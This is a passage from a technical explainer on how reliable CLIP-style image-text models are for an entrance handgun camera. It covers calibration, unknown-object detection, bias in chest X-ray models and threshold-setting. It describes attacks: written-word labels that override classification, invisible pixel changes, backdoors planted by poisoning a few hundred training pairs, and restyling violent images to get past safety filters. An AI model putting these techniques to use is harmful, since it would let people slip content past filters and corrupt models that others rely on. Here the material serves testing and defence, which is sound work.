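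Distribution shift has a similar effect. Suppose the operator calibrates in summer, when 5% of the true labels get a probability below the cutoff of 4%. In winter, coats hide more of what people carry, and 15% of the true labels fall below it. Coverage drops from 95% to 85%, and the program gives no warning. The sets may even get smaller if the model becomes confident in the wrong label. Shift can also make the sets larger, so that they contain the right label more often than planned.

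The CLIP tests don't measure whether the guarantee holds when the kind of picture changes, because calibration and test pictures always came from the same dataset. Tu and colleagues' results on sketches give some hope that confidence changes less under such a shift in image-text models than in ordinary classifiers, but they don't restore the guarantee. The operator needs new labelled pictures after a change of season, camera or lighting. If the object isn't on the label list, no prediction set can contain the right answer.

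### A range for each probability

Credal sets express a different kind of uncertainty, which is about the percentages themselves, because the labelled data don't fully determine them. Instead of 79% for "handgun", the system might return a range from 65% to 88%. Researchers used to get these ranges by training many models and comparing them, which takes too much computation for a large image-text model.

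Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, use a single trained model to get a range for the percentage it gives each class. Their method adds the same number to one class's logit for every picture and checks how well the changed percentages fit the labelled training data. It raises the number and then lowers it, each time until the fit becomes worse than a chosen limit allows. The two extremes give the top and bottom of the range for that class, and the method repeats this for every other class. It needs only logits and labels, and Hofman and colleagues apply it to CLIP.

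An operator could send a picture to a human whenever the top of the range for "handgun" exceeds the alarm threshold. But the limit on the fit isn't an error rate, so a range from 65% to 88% isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate. The method also applies the same shift to every picture, so it can't detect when a picture is unlike anything in the labelled data.

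## Unknown and manipulated images

The softmax always returns a listed label, so the entrance camera needs a separate check for objects that aren't on its list. The simplest check rejects any picture with low confidence. It works when a picture fits all the labels about equally badly, but often fails when an unlisted object resembles a listed one. One of the strongest detectors of 2026 still accepts 58% of such lookalikes. Small, deliberate changes to a picture's pixels can also make CLIP both wrong and more confident.

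### Rejecting pictures with low confidence

The program marks a picture as unknown if the confidence in its top label is below a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose a visitor holds a sandwich, with similarities of 0.16 to "handgun", 0.16 to "power drill" and 0.15 to "umbrella". With a logit scale of 100, the top two labels get only 42% each, so the program marks the picture as unknown at a threshold of 80%. The earlier hair dryer had similarities of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.09, which gave "handgun" 95%, so it passes the same threshold and sets off the alarm.

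A person should review pictures rejected for low confidence, because a half-hidden handgun may also get low confidence, and a program that discarded such pictures would miss it.

To measure how well a check works, researchers run it on known pictures, whose true class is on the list, and on unknown images. An invented test might give these confidences:

| Pictures | Confidence in the top label |
|---|---|
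| 20 known | 98% or more for sixteen of them, then 85%, 70%, 58% and 40% |
| 5 unknown | 97%, 80%, 62%, 45% and 38% |

Here the AUROC, used earlier to compare right answers with wrong ones, is the probability that a randomly chosen known picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The test has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs, and the known picture scores higher in 90 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90.

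The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of unknown pictures that pass at the single threshold where 95% of the known ones pass. Here a threshold of 58% accepts 19 of the 20 known pictures and three of the five unknown ones, so the FPR95 is 60%, which is poor even though the same check has a respectable AUROC.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pictures at the entrance show unlisted objects. With an FPR95 of 60%, the system accepts 1,200 of them along with 7,600 of the 8,000 known pictures, so about 14% of the labels it gives must be wrong. The measure also doesn't show which known pictures make up the rejected 5%, which could include every handgun.

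### A direct test of LiT

In the appendix to *Three Towers*, Kossen and colleagues tested how well low confidence identifies unknown images, using LiT, their own three-tower model and a model trained from scratch. The label list was the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, textures, scenes and photographs of house numbers. The AUROC exceeded 0.95 for the large LiT and three-tower models.

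The results were much weaker when the class list was ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the unknown images were scenes from Places365. The paper shows these results only in plots, with both AUROC and FPR95 on scales of about 0.6 to 0.8, which suggests that the models accepted roughly 60% to 80% of the scenes.

LiT generally did better than the other two methods. Kossen and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suit its frozen image tower, as they do in classification. Pretraining the tower on ImageNet-21k or on the much larger JFT dataset made less difference here than it did for accuracy.

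They also warn that only the label list defines the task for the model. If the list contains the digits from 0 to 9 and the "unknown" images show house numbers, the model should classify them correctly, but the test would count this as a mistake. Scene photographs can cause the same problem less obviously, since a photograph of a kitchen may well contain an object from ImageNet's list. Part of the weak result on Places365 may therefore come from the test. An operator testing the entrance camera should check every "unknown" picture for listed objects, including in the background.

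### How far the best label stands out

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a simple alternative that needs no extra data. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, describe these steps:

1. Compute the picture's cosine similarity with each label, as in ordinary zero-shot classification.
2. Apply the softmax with a logit scale of 1, not the scale of about 100 from training.
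3. Use the largest result as the score, and accept the picture if its score is above a threshold that most known pictures pass.

The lower scale matters most with long lists. Suppose a list of 1,000 classes includes "husky" and "malamute". A picture of a husky has a similarity of 0.30 to both and 0.18 to every other label. A picture of an unknown object has a similarity of 0.27 to one label and 0.18 to the rest. With a scale of 100, the husky gets 50%, because two labels share the probability, while the unknown object gets 89%. With a scale of 1, the husky gets 0.113% and the unknown object 0.109%, so the husky ranks higher. The scores at this lower scale are useful for ranking pictures but can't be read as confidences.

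*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an audit of detectors discussed further below, shows what the score measures. With $K$ labels, similarities $c_k$ and their average $\bar c$, the score is approximately

$$S\approx\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K}\left(\max_k c_k-\bar c\right)$$

The Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) score depends on how far the best label's similarity to the image exceeds the average label's. Lowering every similarity by the same amount doesn't change the score. If a hair dryer resembles a handgun but its similarity to every label is 0.06 lower, MCM therefore gives both images the same score.

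Ming and colleagues tested MCM with ImageNet's classes as the list and four sets of unknown images (one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures) that have since become the usual benchmark. With MCM, the base-size CLIP model averaged an AUROC of 0.908 and an FPR95 of 42.7%. When the score was the highest similarity without a softmax, the FPR95 was 69.1%. *ΔEnergy* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 76.2% for the ordinary top probability on the same four sets.

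Unknown images were much easier to reject with shorter, more specialised lists. MCM accepted only 0.08% of them with a list of car models and 1.9% with a list of dishes. None of the unknown images looked much like a car or a plate of food, so these figures are weak evidence of how well MCM would reject lookalikes.

A supplier's higher accuracy score isn't evidence that its model is better at rejecting unknown images. Adding a classification layer trained on ImageNet labels raised the large CLIP model's accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. But when Ming and colleagues used that layer's top probability to reject images, the FPR95 was 53.7%, worse than the 38.2% for MCM without the layer.

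MCM comes with a proof that, at a high enough temperature, its softmax does at least as well at detecting unknown images as the highest similarity alone. The proof assumes that, for every unknown image, the second-best label is only slightly more similar to the image than the remaining labels are on average. A picture of a forest may meet this condition when the labels are household objects, but a picture of a hair dryer probably won't if the labels include both "handgun" and "power drill".

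Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, point out another assumption, that each picture contains a single object in the centre. Their method adds a score from parts of the picture, so a small listed object can still count. A visitor at the entrance may carry an umbrella, which is listed, and something unlisted. A picture-level check could accept the picture because of the umbrella, so the operator has to decide in advance whether one known object is enough to accept a picture.

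### Labels for everything else

A label list is cheap to extend, so a detector can also compare the picture with thousands of words that are not on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call these negative labels and their method NegLabel:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words.
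2. Compare the text embedding of each word with those of the listed labels.
3. Keep the 10,000 words that are least like the listed labels.
4. For each picture, compute the share of the total softmax weight that goes to the listed labels.
5. Reject the picture if that share is too low.

With listed labels $t_k$, negative labels $n_j$ and logit scale $s$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{s\cos(x,t_k)}}{\sum_k e^{s\cos(x,t_k)}+\sum_j e^{s\cos(x,n_j)}}$$

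Adding up the weights of the listed labels avoids the husky and malamute problem, since it doesn't matter which of the two gets the weight. The program divides the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results, so that one accidental match affects the final score less.

Jiang and colleagues give a statistical reason for using so many negative labels. Suppose a known picture has a 1% chance of matching each label by accident, and an unknown picture has a 2% chance. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, so the unknown picture can easily get fewer matches than the known one by chance. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and the actual numbers typically vary by only 10 and 14.

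This assumes that the matches are independent and that later words are as useful as the first ones. In the tests, the average FPR95 on the four usual sets was 36.1% with 1,000 words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. The later words are closer to the listed labels, so known pictures match them more often.

NegLabel's acceptance rate for unknown images averaged 25.4%, against 43.9% for MCM in the same comparison, but it varied widely by image type. NegLabel accepted only 1.9% of the plant pictures but 43.6% of the textures. The method assumes that some word in the database describes the unknown image better than the listed labels do.

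If "hair dryer" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.28 to the picture, the score falls to 0.3% and the program rejects the picture. But step 3 gives priority to words unlike the listed labels, and "hair dryer" may be too close to "power drill" to be selected. An operator who expects hair dryers should add that label by hand.

### Learning from the incoming pictures

Newer methods use the pictures that arrive during operation to find out what the unknown objects look like. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, reduced the average FPR95 on the four usual sets to 6.7%, compared with 14.0% for InterNeg, the best earlier method in their comparison. TINS works as follows:

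1. Average the image embeddings of 16 known pictures per class.
2. Choose 2,000 dictionary words that are far from these averages as the first negative labels.
3. When a new picture gets a low score, learn a text embedding that matches it but stays away from the averages of the known classes.
4. Discard this embedding if it matches any class's average as well as that class's own label does.
5. Use the remaining embeddings as additional negative labels for later pictures.

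Steps 3 and 4 are needed because some low-scoring pictures are actually known. For example, a half-hidden handgun might get a low score, and the program could then learn to treat similar pictures as unknown. Adding new negative labels without TINS's safeguards gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, slightly worse than MCM, which learns nothing.

TINS needs images of the known classes as well as their names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, reserves the term "zero-shot" for detectors that use no such images in training or operation, so TINS doesn't qualify. The gain from using more than four images per class is small, so the requirement is modest for a short list of classes. But the detector also changes as it runs. Two cameras that start with identical settings can later judge the same picture differently, and a test doesn't fully describe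 how the system will behave days later.

The order of the images also matters. When the four kinds of unknown images arrived one after another, the average FPR95 was 9.6%, or 14.1% without a component that Yang and colleagues designed for such changes. They chose the method's settings using the four usual sets, so the 6.7% figure is probably somewhat optimistic for other images.

### Unknown objects that look like listed ones

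OpenOOD, another benchmark, separates "far" unknown images, which differ clearly from the listed classes, from "near" ones, which resemble them. The following FPR95 values, in percent, come from TINS and *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), whose own method is called CoEvo. ImageNet's classes are the label list throughout:

| Method | Far unknown images | Near unknown images |
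|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| NegLabel | 23.7 | 69.5 |
| CSP | 21.5 | 73.1 |
| AdaNeg | 17.3 | 67.5 |
| InterNeg | 17.0 | 65.4 |
| CoEvo, starting from NegLabel's words | 15.2 | 64.6 |
| TINS | 13.0 | 57.9 |

The rate fell 56 points from MCM to TINS for far images but only 21 points for near ones. CSP, which uses a wider pool of dictionary phrases, does better than NegLabel on far images but worse on near ones. A supplier who quotes only the usual benchmark could therefore report an improvement even though the system has become worse at rejecting lookalikes.

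A larger model helps, but the error rate remains high. *ClusterMine* (2025) ran a version of NegLabel with 40,000 words on a much larger CLIP model. On NINCO, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the FPR95 was still 47.1%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 60.9% on the same set for its own method.

Some tests with similar classes gave much better results. Ming and colleagues listed ten ImageNet classes and took the unknown images from 20 similar classes, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM accepted 5.0% of the unknown images, and 12.9% when the two sets were swapped. The length of the list probably explains much of the difference, since an unknown object is more likely to resemble one of 1,000 labels than one of ten. Jiang and colleagues also found more errors with a longer list. MCM's FPR95 was 2.5% with ten listed classes and 100 unknown ones, but 60.0% when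 the sets were swapped. NegLabel reduced these rates to 1.7% and 40.2%.

The entrance camera's list is short, which helps, but hair dryers and toy guns resemble handguns more closely than a wolf resembles most dogs. The operator needs an FPR95 measured specifically on these objects. Mixing them with thousands of pictures of sandwiches and scarves would give a much lower FPR95 without making the system safer.

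### No detector works everywhere

Choosing the detector with the best benchmark result is risky too. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 label lists and their images, from ImageNet to birds, satellite images and line drawings. Each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one list. They also compared CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on 13 groups of tests, and in seven of those groups the best detector changed with the model.

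One explanation for why MCM works better on some datasets than others distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The level is the highest similarity between the picture and any label, and the sharpness is how far that label stands out from the others. On ImageNet, sharpness separates known from unknown pictures well, which suits MCM because it relies on sharpness. On a list of bird species, the level is more informative, and MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for a detector that uses the highest similarity. On satellite images and line drawings, known pictures don't match any label sharply, and MCM was close to chance.

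NegLabel also depends on its dictionary. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. The selection step had hardly adapted to the new task, since at least 89% of the negative labels were the same as for ImageNet.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a way to keep both kinds of evidence. The program runs the chosen detector and computes the level and the sharpness. It converts each of the three results into a percentile among 1,000 known pictures, which need no labels, and uses the lowest percentile as the score. Suppose only 1% of known pictures have a highest similarity as low as the hair dryer's 0.22. The hair dryer then scores 1%, however clearly "handgun" stands out, so the program can reject it.

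This reduced MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, averaged over three families of datasets. The gaps between the best and worst of five detectors also shrank, from 22–43 points to 2–4, so the choice of detector mattered less. But on ImageNet, MCM's rate only fell from 60.0% to 53.9%. De la Jara and colleagues developed the method on smaller versions of the same tasks, and they don't claim a guaranteed error rate.

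A low level can also come from poor light or a partly covered object. At the entrance, the method would therefore send more images of half-hidden handguns to a human reviewer, along with those of hair dryers. This is good if the operator has enough reviewers.

### Words in the picture

Web captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. Contrastive image-text models therefore learn to read to some extent, and a written word can affect their classification more than the object beside it. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). CLIP classified a photographed apple correctly with 86% confidence. After they attached a paper label with the word "iPod" to the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

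This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. SCAM, a 2025 dataset, allows a broader test. It has over a thousand photographs of everyday objects next to a handwritten word for something else, and the same photographs without the word. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the word from the difficulty of recognising the object.

Printed words can affect the scores at the entrance even when nobody intends any harm. A band's T-shirt with the word "guns" could raise the score for "handgun", and the word "umbrella" on a long bag could lower it. The checks for unknown images offer little protection. A word that names a listed class raises the image's similarity to that label, so the level of similarity and the sharpness of the score distribution can both look normal.

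LiT may be less affected by text in an image, because an image tower trained on object labels may have learned less about reading than one trained on captions, but this is an untested guess. The operator can photograph each object with no word, with an unrelated word and with the name of another listed class, then compare the labels and confidences. The operator can also cover any text that a separate program finds and run the model again. If the label changes, a person should review the picture.

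### Small changes to the pixels

Someone who controls an image file can change its pixels slightly, often invisibly, so that the model chooses the wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. This matters most where outsiders supply the files, as in screening uploaded pictures. For a camera, it matters if someone can alter the pictures before they reach the model.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLIPure* that CLIP's accuracy can fall to zero on manipulated images. Ordinary image classifiers are similarly vulnerable. The model may not become less certain on these images, which makes the problem worse for anyone relying on its confidence. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's uncertainty on original CIFAR-10 images and on altered versions in which each colour value, on a scale from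 0 to 255, had changed by at most 1. CLIP was often less uncertain about the altered images, and the researchers saw the same trend on several other datasets.

A confidence threshold can therefore make matters worse by sending some difficult but unaltered images to a reviewer while accepting the manipulated ones. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this. With two labels, it changes every confidence value but not how the images rank by confidence, so the manipulated images still rank above the unaltered ones.

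Lu and colleagues measure uncertainty in a way that also uses the absolute similarities. Each label receives an amount of evidence

$$\alpha_k=\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x,t_k)+1}{0.07}\right)$$

The ratios between these amounts determine the labels' probabilities, and their sum measures the total evidence. The hair dryer's similarities are all 0.06 lower than the handgun's, so its sum is only 42% as large, although the probabilities are the same. The sum alone doesn't stop an attack, because altered pixels can also raise the similarities. The researchers therefore fine-tune the image tower so that an altered picture produces nearly the same distribution of evidence as the original.

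They report better calibration under attack on 16 classification datasets, and accuracy on altered images that is competitive with other defences. The method changes LiT's frozen image tower, so the model's accuracy, temperature and threshold for unknown images all need to be measured again.

Zhang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct the image embedding before classification. One version of their defence, CLIPure, moves the embedding towards that of the unfinished sentence "a photo of a", which stands for an ordinary photograph of anything. The following table shows accuracy on altered pictures:

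| Test set | Largest change per colour value | Best earlier defence | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 71.7% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 59.6% | 72.6% |

Across 13 other datasets, CLIPure was roughly twice as accurate as FARE, an earlier defence that trains the model on altered pictures, for changes of up to 4. Zhang and colleagues say that such training clearly lowers CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't carry over to other types of attack. A correction applied during use needs no examples of the attack, so it has a better chance against new types.

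Even in the developers' own tests, the defended model misclassified more than a quarter of the altered ImageNet pictures. The results cover accuracy but not calibration, so a defence that restores the right label for 73% of pictures could still leave the model very confident in its wrong labels for the other 27%. An operator who relies on a confidence threshold needs to measure how many altered pictures the model misclassifies with confidence above that threshold.

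### Poisoned training data

Manipulation can also occur in the training data. Developers collect millions of captioned images from the web and can't check every pair, so someone who adds misleading pairs may be able to influence the finished model.

Carlini and Terzis showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) that altering 300 of three million image-text training pairs was enough to make a model misclassify pictures that contained a particular small patch, called a trigger. This kind of manipulation is called a backdoor. Altering three pairs could be enough to change the label of one chosen picture.

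A backdoor acts only when its trigger is present, so a model with one can have normal accuracy and calibration on any test set of ordinary pictures, however large. Confidence does not warn of the backdoor either, because the model learned to match the trigger with the wrong caption in the same way as it learned to match a drill with the word "drill", and can therefore give the wrong label high confidence.

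Freezing the image tower limits what poisoned captions can do in LiT. They can change how the text tower places a phrase, but they can't train the image tower to respond to a patch. The image tower may still have a backdoor from its earlier training, and every LiT model built on it would inherit that backdoor. An operator who buys two products as a safeguard against this should check that they don't share an image tower.

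### Which test reveals which failure

A confidence of 95% doesn't rule out any of the failures in this section. Each one needs its own test, with pictures that an ordinary accuracy test leaves out:

| Possible failure | What can happen to confidence | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted object unlike any label | Often low, but not reliably | FPR95 on varied objects from the entrance |
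| Unlisted object that resembles a label | As high as for the real object | A separate FPR95 for hair dryers, toy guns and other lookalikes |
| Known and unknown objects together | High because of the known one | Pictures with both, checked for whether the system reports the unknown one |
| A written word overrides the object | Very high for the word | The same object with and without words |
| Small pixel changes | Can be higher than for the original | Accuracy and confidence on altered copies, with all defences switched on |
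| Backdoor from training | Normal until the trigger appears | Checks of the training data and the model's origin, since ordinary test pictures rarely contain the trigger |

The operator can carry out the first four tests with borrowed objects and a few sheets of paper. The test with altered pixels needs a specialist who knows which defences the system uses, because a defence can look strong against an attack that doesn't take it into account. Good test results are weak evidence that the system has no backdoor unless the tester has some idea of what the trigger might be.

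## What to require before relying on the output

An operator should rely on a contrastive image-text model only after testing the exact model version, label list and threshold on pictures from the place where it will be used. This testing matters because evaluations of models already in use have found that CLIP-based filters miss many unsafe images, and that a chest X-ray model that matches radiologists in accuracy overlooks disease more often in some groups of patients. At the entrance, even a good system would raise about 100 false alarms for each real handgun, so the operator also has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each handgun detected.

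### Filters for unsafe images

Contrastive models are already used to detect unsafe images. LAION has used two CLIP-based classifiers to find unsafe images in its public collections, and the image generator Stable Diffusion has a CLIP-based filter that checks each new image against 20 sensitive concepts. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested these filters and several others in *UnsafeBench*.

The images came from searching one collection of web images and one of AI-generated images with 158 keywords for unsafe content. Two people labelled each result independently, and a third decided where they disagreed. This left about 10,100 usable images, 40% of them unsafe, in 11 categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. The labellers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the filters' "errors" are therefore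 on images that people also disagree about.

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. These are some of the results for filters built on CLIP:

| Filter | Category | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Sexual | 0.83 | 0.73 |
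| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| MultiHeaded | Violence | 0.25 | 0.53 |

MultiHeaded is the only one of these that does better on AI-generated images, and the only one trained on them. Redrawing a violent photograph as an oil painting, or cutting it into a grid, often got it past a filter trained on real photographs.

In the test for hateful content, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V, a text-generating model from OpenAI, missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. If one in 1,000 images on a platform were hateful, every million images would include 1,000 hateful ones. Q16 would catch 694 of these and also flag about 166,000 harmless images. The real number of false flags would probably be lower, because the safe images in this test came from searches for hateful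 content and look more suspicious than ordinary photographs. Still, a platform can't work out its moderators' workload from an F1 score measured on a collection that is 40% unsafe.

### Chest X-rays

CheXzero is a contrastive model trained on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three board-certified radiologists on the same 666 X-rays. For the three conditions the paper shows in detail, CheXzero's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94, and it matched or outperformed the radiologists.

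They then set a threshold and compared how often the model missed disease in different groups. The gaps between women and men, between older and younger patients, and between Black and white patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists. On a much larger collection from Boston, the model was more likely to call an ill patient healthy if the patient was a woman, Black, or aged 18 to 40. This error was even more common for Black women.

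Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of them, and by 24 points on the worst. The gaps between age groups were larger, exceeding 20 points on 45 of the 48. Some of these figures are based on few patients. For instance, the 100-point gap for tracheostomy tubes comes from 163 images across all ages, and probably only a handful show young adults.

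Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models, including CheXzero, and also found clear gaps by age. Their gaps by sex and race were smaller. The choice of measure may explain much of the difference, because they mainly compared how well each model ranks patients within a group. Suppose a model scores every woman 10 points lower than it would score a man in the same condition. It ranks women as accurately as it ranks men, but any shared threshold will miss more ill women. A hospital therefore needs the miss rate for each group at the threshold it will use.

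Sourget and colleagues also studied pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest drain. Five of the six models did worse on X-rays without a drain, which suggests that they partly recognise the drain rather than the collapsed lung. The patients they are worst at finding include those who have not been treated yet. Similarly, if the two guards who carry the staged handguns in a test at the entrance always wear the same jacket, the model could partly recognise the jacket rather than the handgun.

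All six models that Sourget and colleagues tested were miscalibrated. They calculated each probability by applying a softmax to the scores for two labels, one naming the disease and the other reading "Chest No Findings". Three models gave nearly every X-ray a probability of about 50%. Two of these still ranked patients acceptably, so a threshold slightly above or below 50% might work, but one at 80% would flag nobody.

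### Cameras

The evidence for security cameras is more limited. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues tested the model on 515 low-resolution images from 12 surveillance videos, using lists of labels they had written themselves. It chose the right description for 91.8% of the images. When they added a wrong description that was close to the right one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and the model chose the close one 40.7% of the time. Its results on fine details were near random. Telling a handgun from a drill involves both difficulties, because the two look similar and an object in someone's hand is a fine detail in most camera images.

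*SAFIRE* (2026) tests newer models on 20 kinds of scene involving fire and smoke, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Meta CLIP 2 had the highest accuracy with typed labels, at 72.2%. Results for a single class varied a lot between models. One of Meta's CLIP models recognised over 90% of the firework scenes, while one of OpenAI's recognised 71%. Overall accuracy counts mistaking one kind of fire for another as heavily as missing a fire, so an operator who only wants a fire alarm would need to know how often the model misses a fire of any kind.

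Guns are harder to detect than fires in some ways. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists five difficulties, all of which apply at the entrance: the small size of guns in the picture, poor video quality, changing light, similar-looking objects, and a shortage of labelled footage.

### Uses the developers rule out

OpenAI treats every deployed use of CLIP as out of scope in the model's documentation on Hugging Face's *clip vit large patch14* page. It advises against even restricted uses such as image search unless someone has tested the model thoroughly in that setting with a fixed list of classes. OpenAI says this testing is needed because CLIP's performance varies so much with the list. It calls surveillance and facial recognition "always out-of-scope regardless of performance" because it considered using AI for such tasks premature.

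The entrance camera is surveillance, so a supplier who builds it on CLIP is going against the developer's explicit advice, even if the test results are good. This advice covers OpenAI's CLIP models, so a supplier who uses SigLIP 2 or a LiT model should show the buyer that model's equivalent documents and licence.

Zhai and colleagues warn in the LiT paper that their method makes it easier to attach a malicious, offensive or obscene text tower to an existing image model. Someone could, for example, train a text tower on captions that link certain faces with crimes. The developers of a published image model have no practical way to stop this, since the image model itself doesn't change. The paper calls for more research on how to give such models the behaviour people want, but offers no safeguard. A buyer should therefore ask who trained the text tower and on what captions, even if the image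 tower comes from a well-known company.

### A hundred false alarms for each handgun

Suppose the entrance camera takes 10,000 pictures a day, one of which shows a handgun. The system catches 95% of handguns and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other pictures. It produces about 100 false alarms and 0.95 true ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 106 is real. It misses a handgun about once every 20 days.

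Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If a guard looks at each picture for 30 seconds, the false alarms take 50 minutes a day, but if each alarm sends armed police to a visitor, the system is unusable.

To choose a threshold, the operator can add up the costs for a day, with $F$ again standing for a false alarm and $M$ for a missed handgun:

$$\text{cost}=F\times\text{false alarms}+M\times\text{missed handguns}$$

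The following table compares three invented thresholds for the same camera. The last three columns give the daily cost, in units of one false alarm, for operators who consider a miss 19, 1,000 or 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm:

| Threshold | Handguns caught | False alarms a day | M = 19F | M = 1,000F | M = 20,000F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 10 | 14 | 210 | 4,010 |
| Medium | 95% | 100 | 101 | 150 | 1,100 |
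| Low | 99% | 500 | 500 | 510 | 700 |
| No camera | 0% | 0 | 19 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The best threshold is different for each operator. For the one with a ratio of 19, it is the high threshold, which is still only slightly better than having no camera. The medium threshold would catch more handguns but be five times as bad for that operator as having no camera.

The medium threshold is better than the high one when a miss is more than 600 times as bad as a false alarm, because it causes 90 more false alarms a day and prevents 0.15 misses (90 / 0.15 = 600). The low threshold is best when a miss is more than 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

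Nobody can measure these ratios exactly, but the operator can change them. A guard's quick look is far less disruptive than a police response, so the camera can alert the guard at a low threshold, and the guard calls the police only after seeing a handgun in the picture.

### Why 95% on the screen can't be the threshold

It might seem natural to sound the alarm whenever the screen shows at least 95% for "handgun". But that percentage ignores how rare handguns are and how harmful each kind of error is. With only two labels, "handgun" and "harmless object", an alarm is worthwhile when the displayed probability $p$ satisfies

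$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{F}{M}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of pictures that show a handgun. With one handgun in 10,000 pictures, the right threshold is 99.8% for the operator with a ratio of 19, 91% for the one with a ratio of 1,000, and 33% for the one with a ratio of 20,000. A picture with 95% should set off the alarm for two of them.

Even these thresholds are right only if the logit scale suits the entrance, so it is safer not to treat the model's score as a probability. The operator can instead run labelled pictures through the system, count the handguns caught and the false alarms at many thresholds, and choose the one whose errors would do the least harm, given how often people actually bring handguns.

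The count should also be of visitors rather than pictures. If each visitor appears in 20 consecutive pictures, a man with a drill may set off several alarms within a few seconds, but they disturb the guard only once. The system likewise has several chances to detect a visitor's handgun, although these chances aren't independent if a coat covers the gun in every picture.

### The acceptance test, step by step

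An operator can work through the following steps before letting the system raise real alarms:

1. **Fix the system.** Write down the model version, the label list, the templates, the logit scale, the way the program crops and resizes pictures, and any feature that adapts the model during use.
2. **Collect local pictures.** These should include ordinary visitors, staged handguns, look-alikes such as drills and toy guns, and objects that aren't on the list.
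3. **Measure errors by class and group.** Count missed handguns separately for each way of carrying them, and false alarms separately for different groups of visitors.
4. **Correct the confidence.** Fit the temperature on labelled pictures that nobody will use for the final test.
5. **Set the threshold** from the costs and the real frequency of handguns.
6. **Test again** on pictures that played no part in steps 3 to 5, with a pass mark written down beforehand.
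7. **Monitor the system**, and repeat the test after any change.

The first step matters because small changes in wording can invalidate the results of the later steps. In Tang and Jacob's posture test, Meta CLIP 2 got 68.8% right with the plainest labels but only 55.1% with more detailed ones, such as "a person standing still and upright". OpenAI's CLIP fell from 71.2% to 52.6%. The study is small, but drops of 14 and 19 points on 285 photographs are too large to be due to chance. A supplier could make such a change in a routine update without thinking of it as a new model.

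When collecting pictures, the operator should vary the people, clothes, handguns and lighting, and have the same people also carry harmless objects. Otherwise the test may measure how well the system recognises a particular guard. Pictures from one visitor or one staged scene should all go into the same step, because using them both to set the threshold and to run the final test will make the system look better than it is.

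Error rates for some groups can differ greatly from the average. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% overall, but 0.5% for nine tenths of visitors and 5.5% for the remaining tenth, perhaps people in wheelchairs or bulky work clothes. That tenth then accounts for 55% of the false alarms. The chest X-ray results are a good reason to compare groups by sex, age and skin colour as well, even if nobody expects a difference.

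Tu and colleagues found that about 50 pictures were enough to fit a temperature, but the final test needs far more. If the system fails step 6 and the supplier adjusts it, the operator needs new pictures for the next attempt, because repeating the test on the same ones would gradually fit the system to them.

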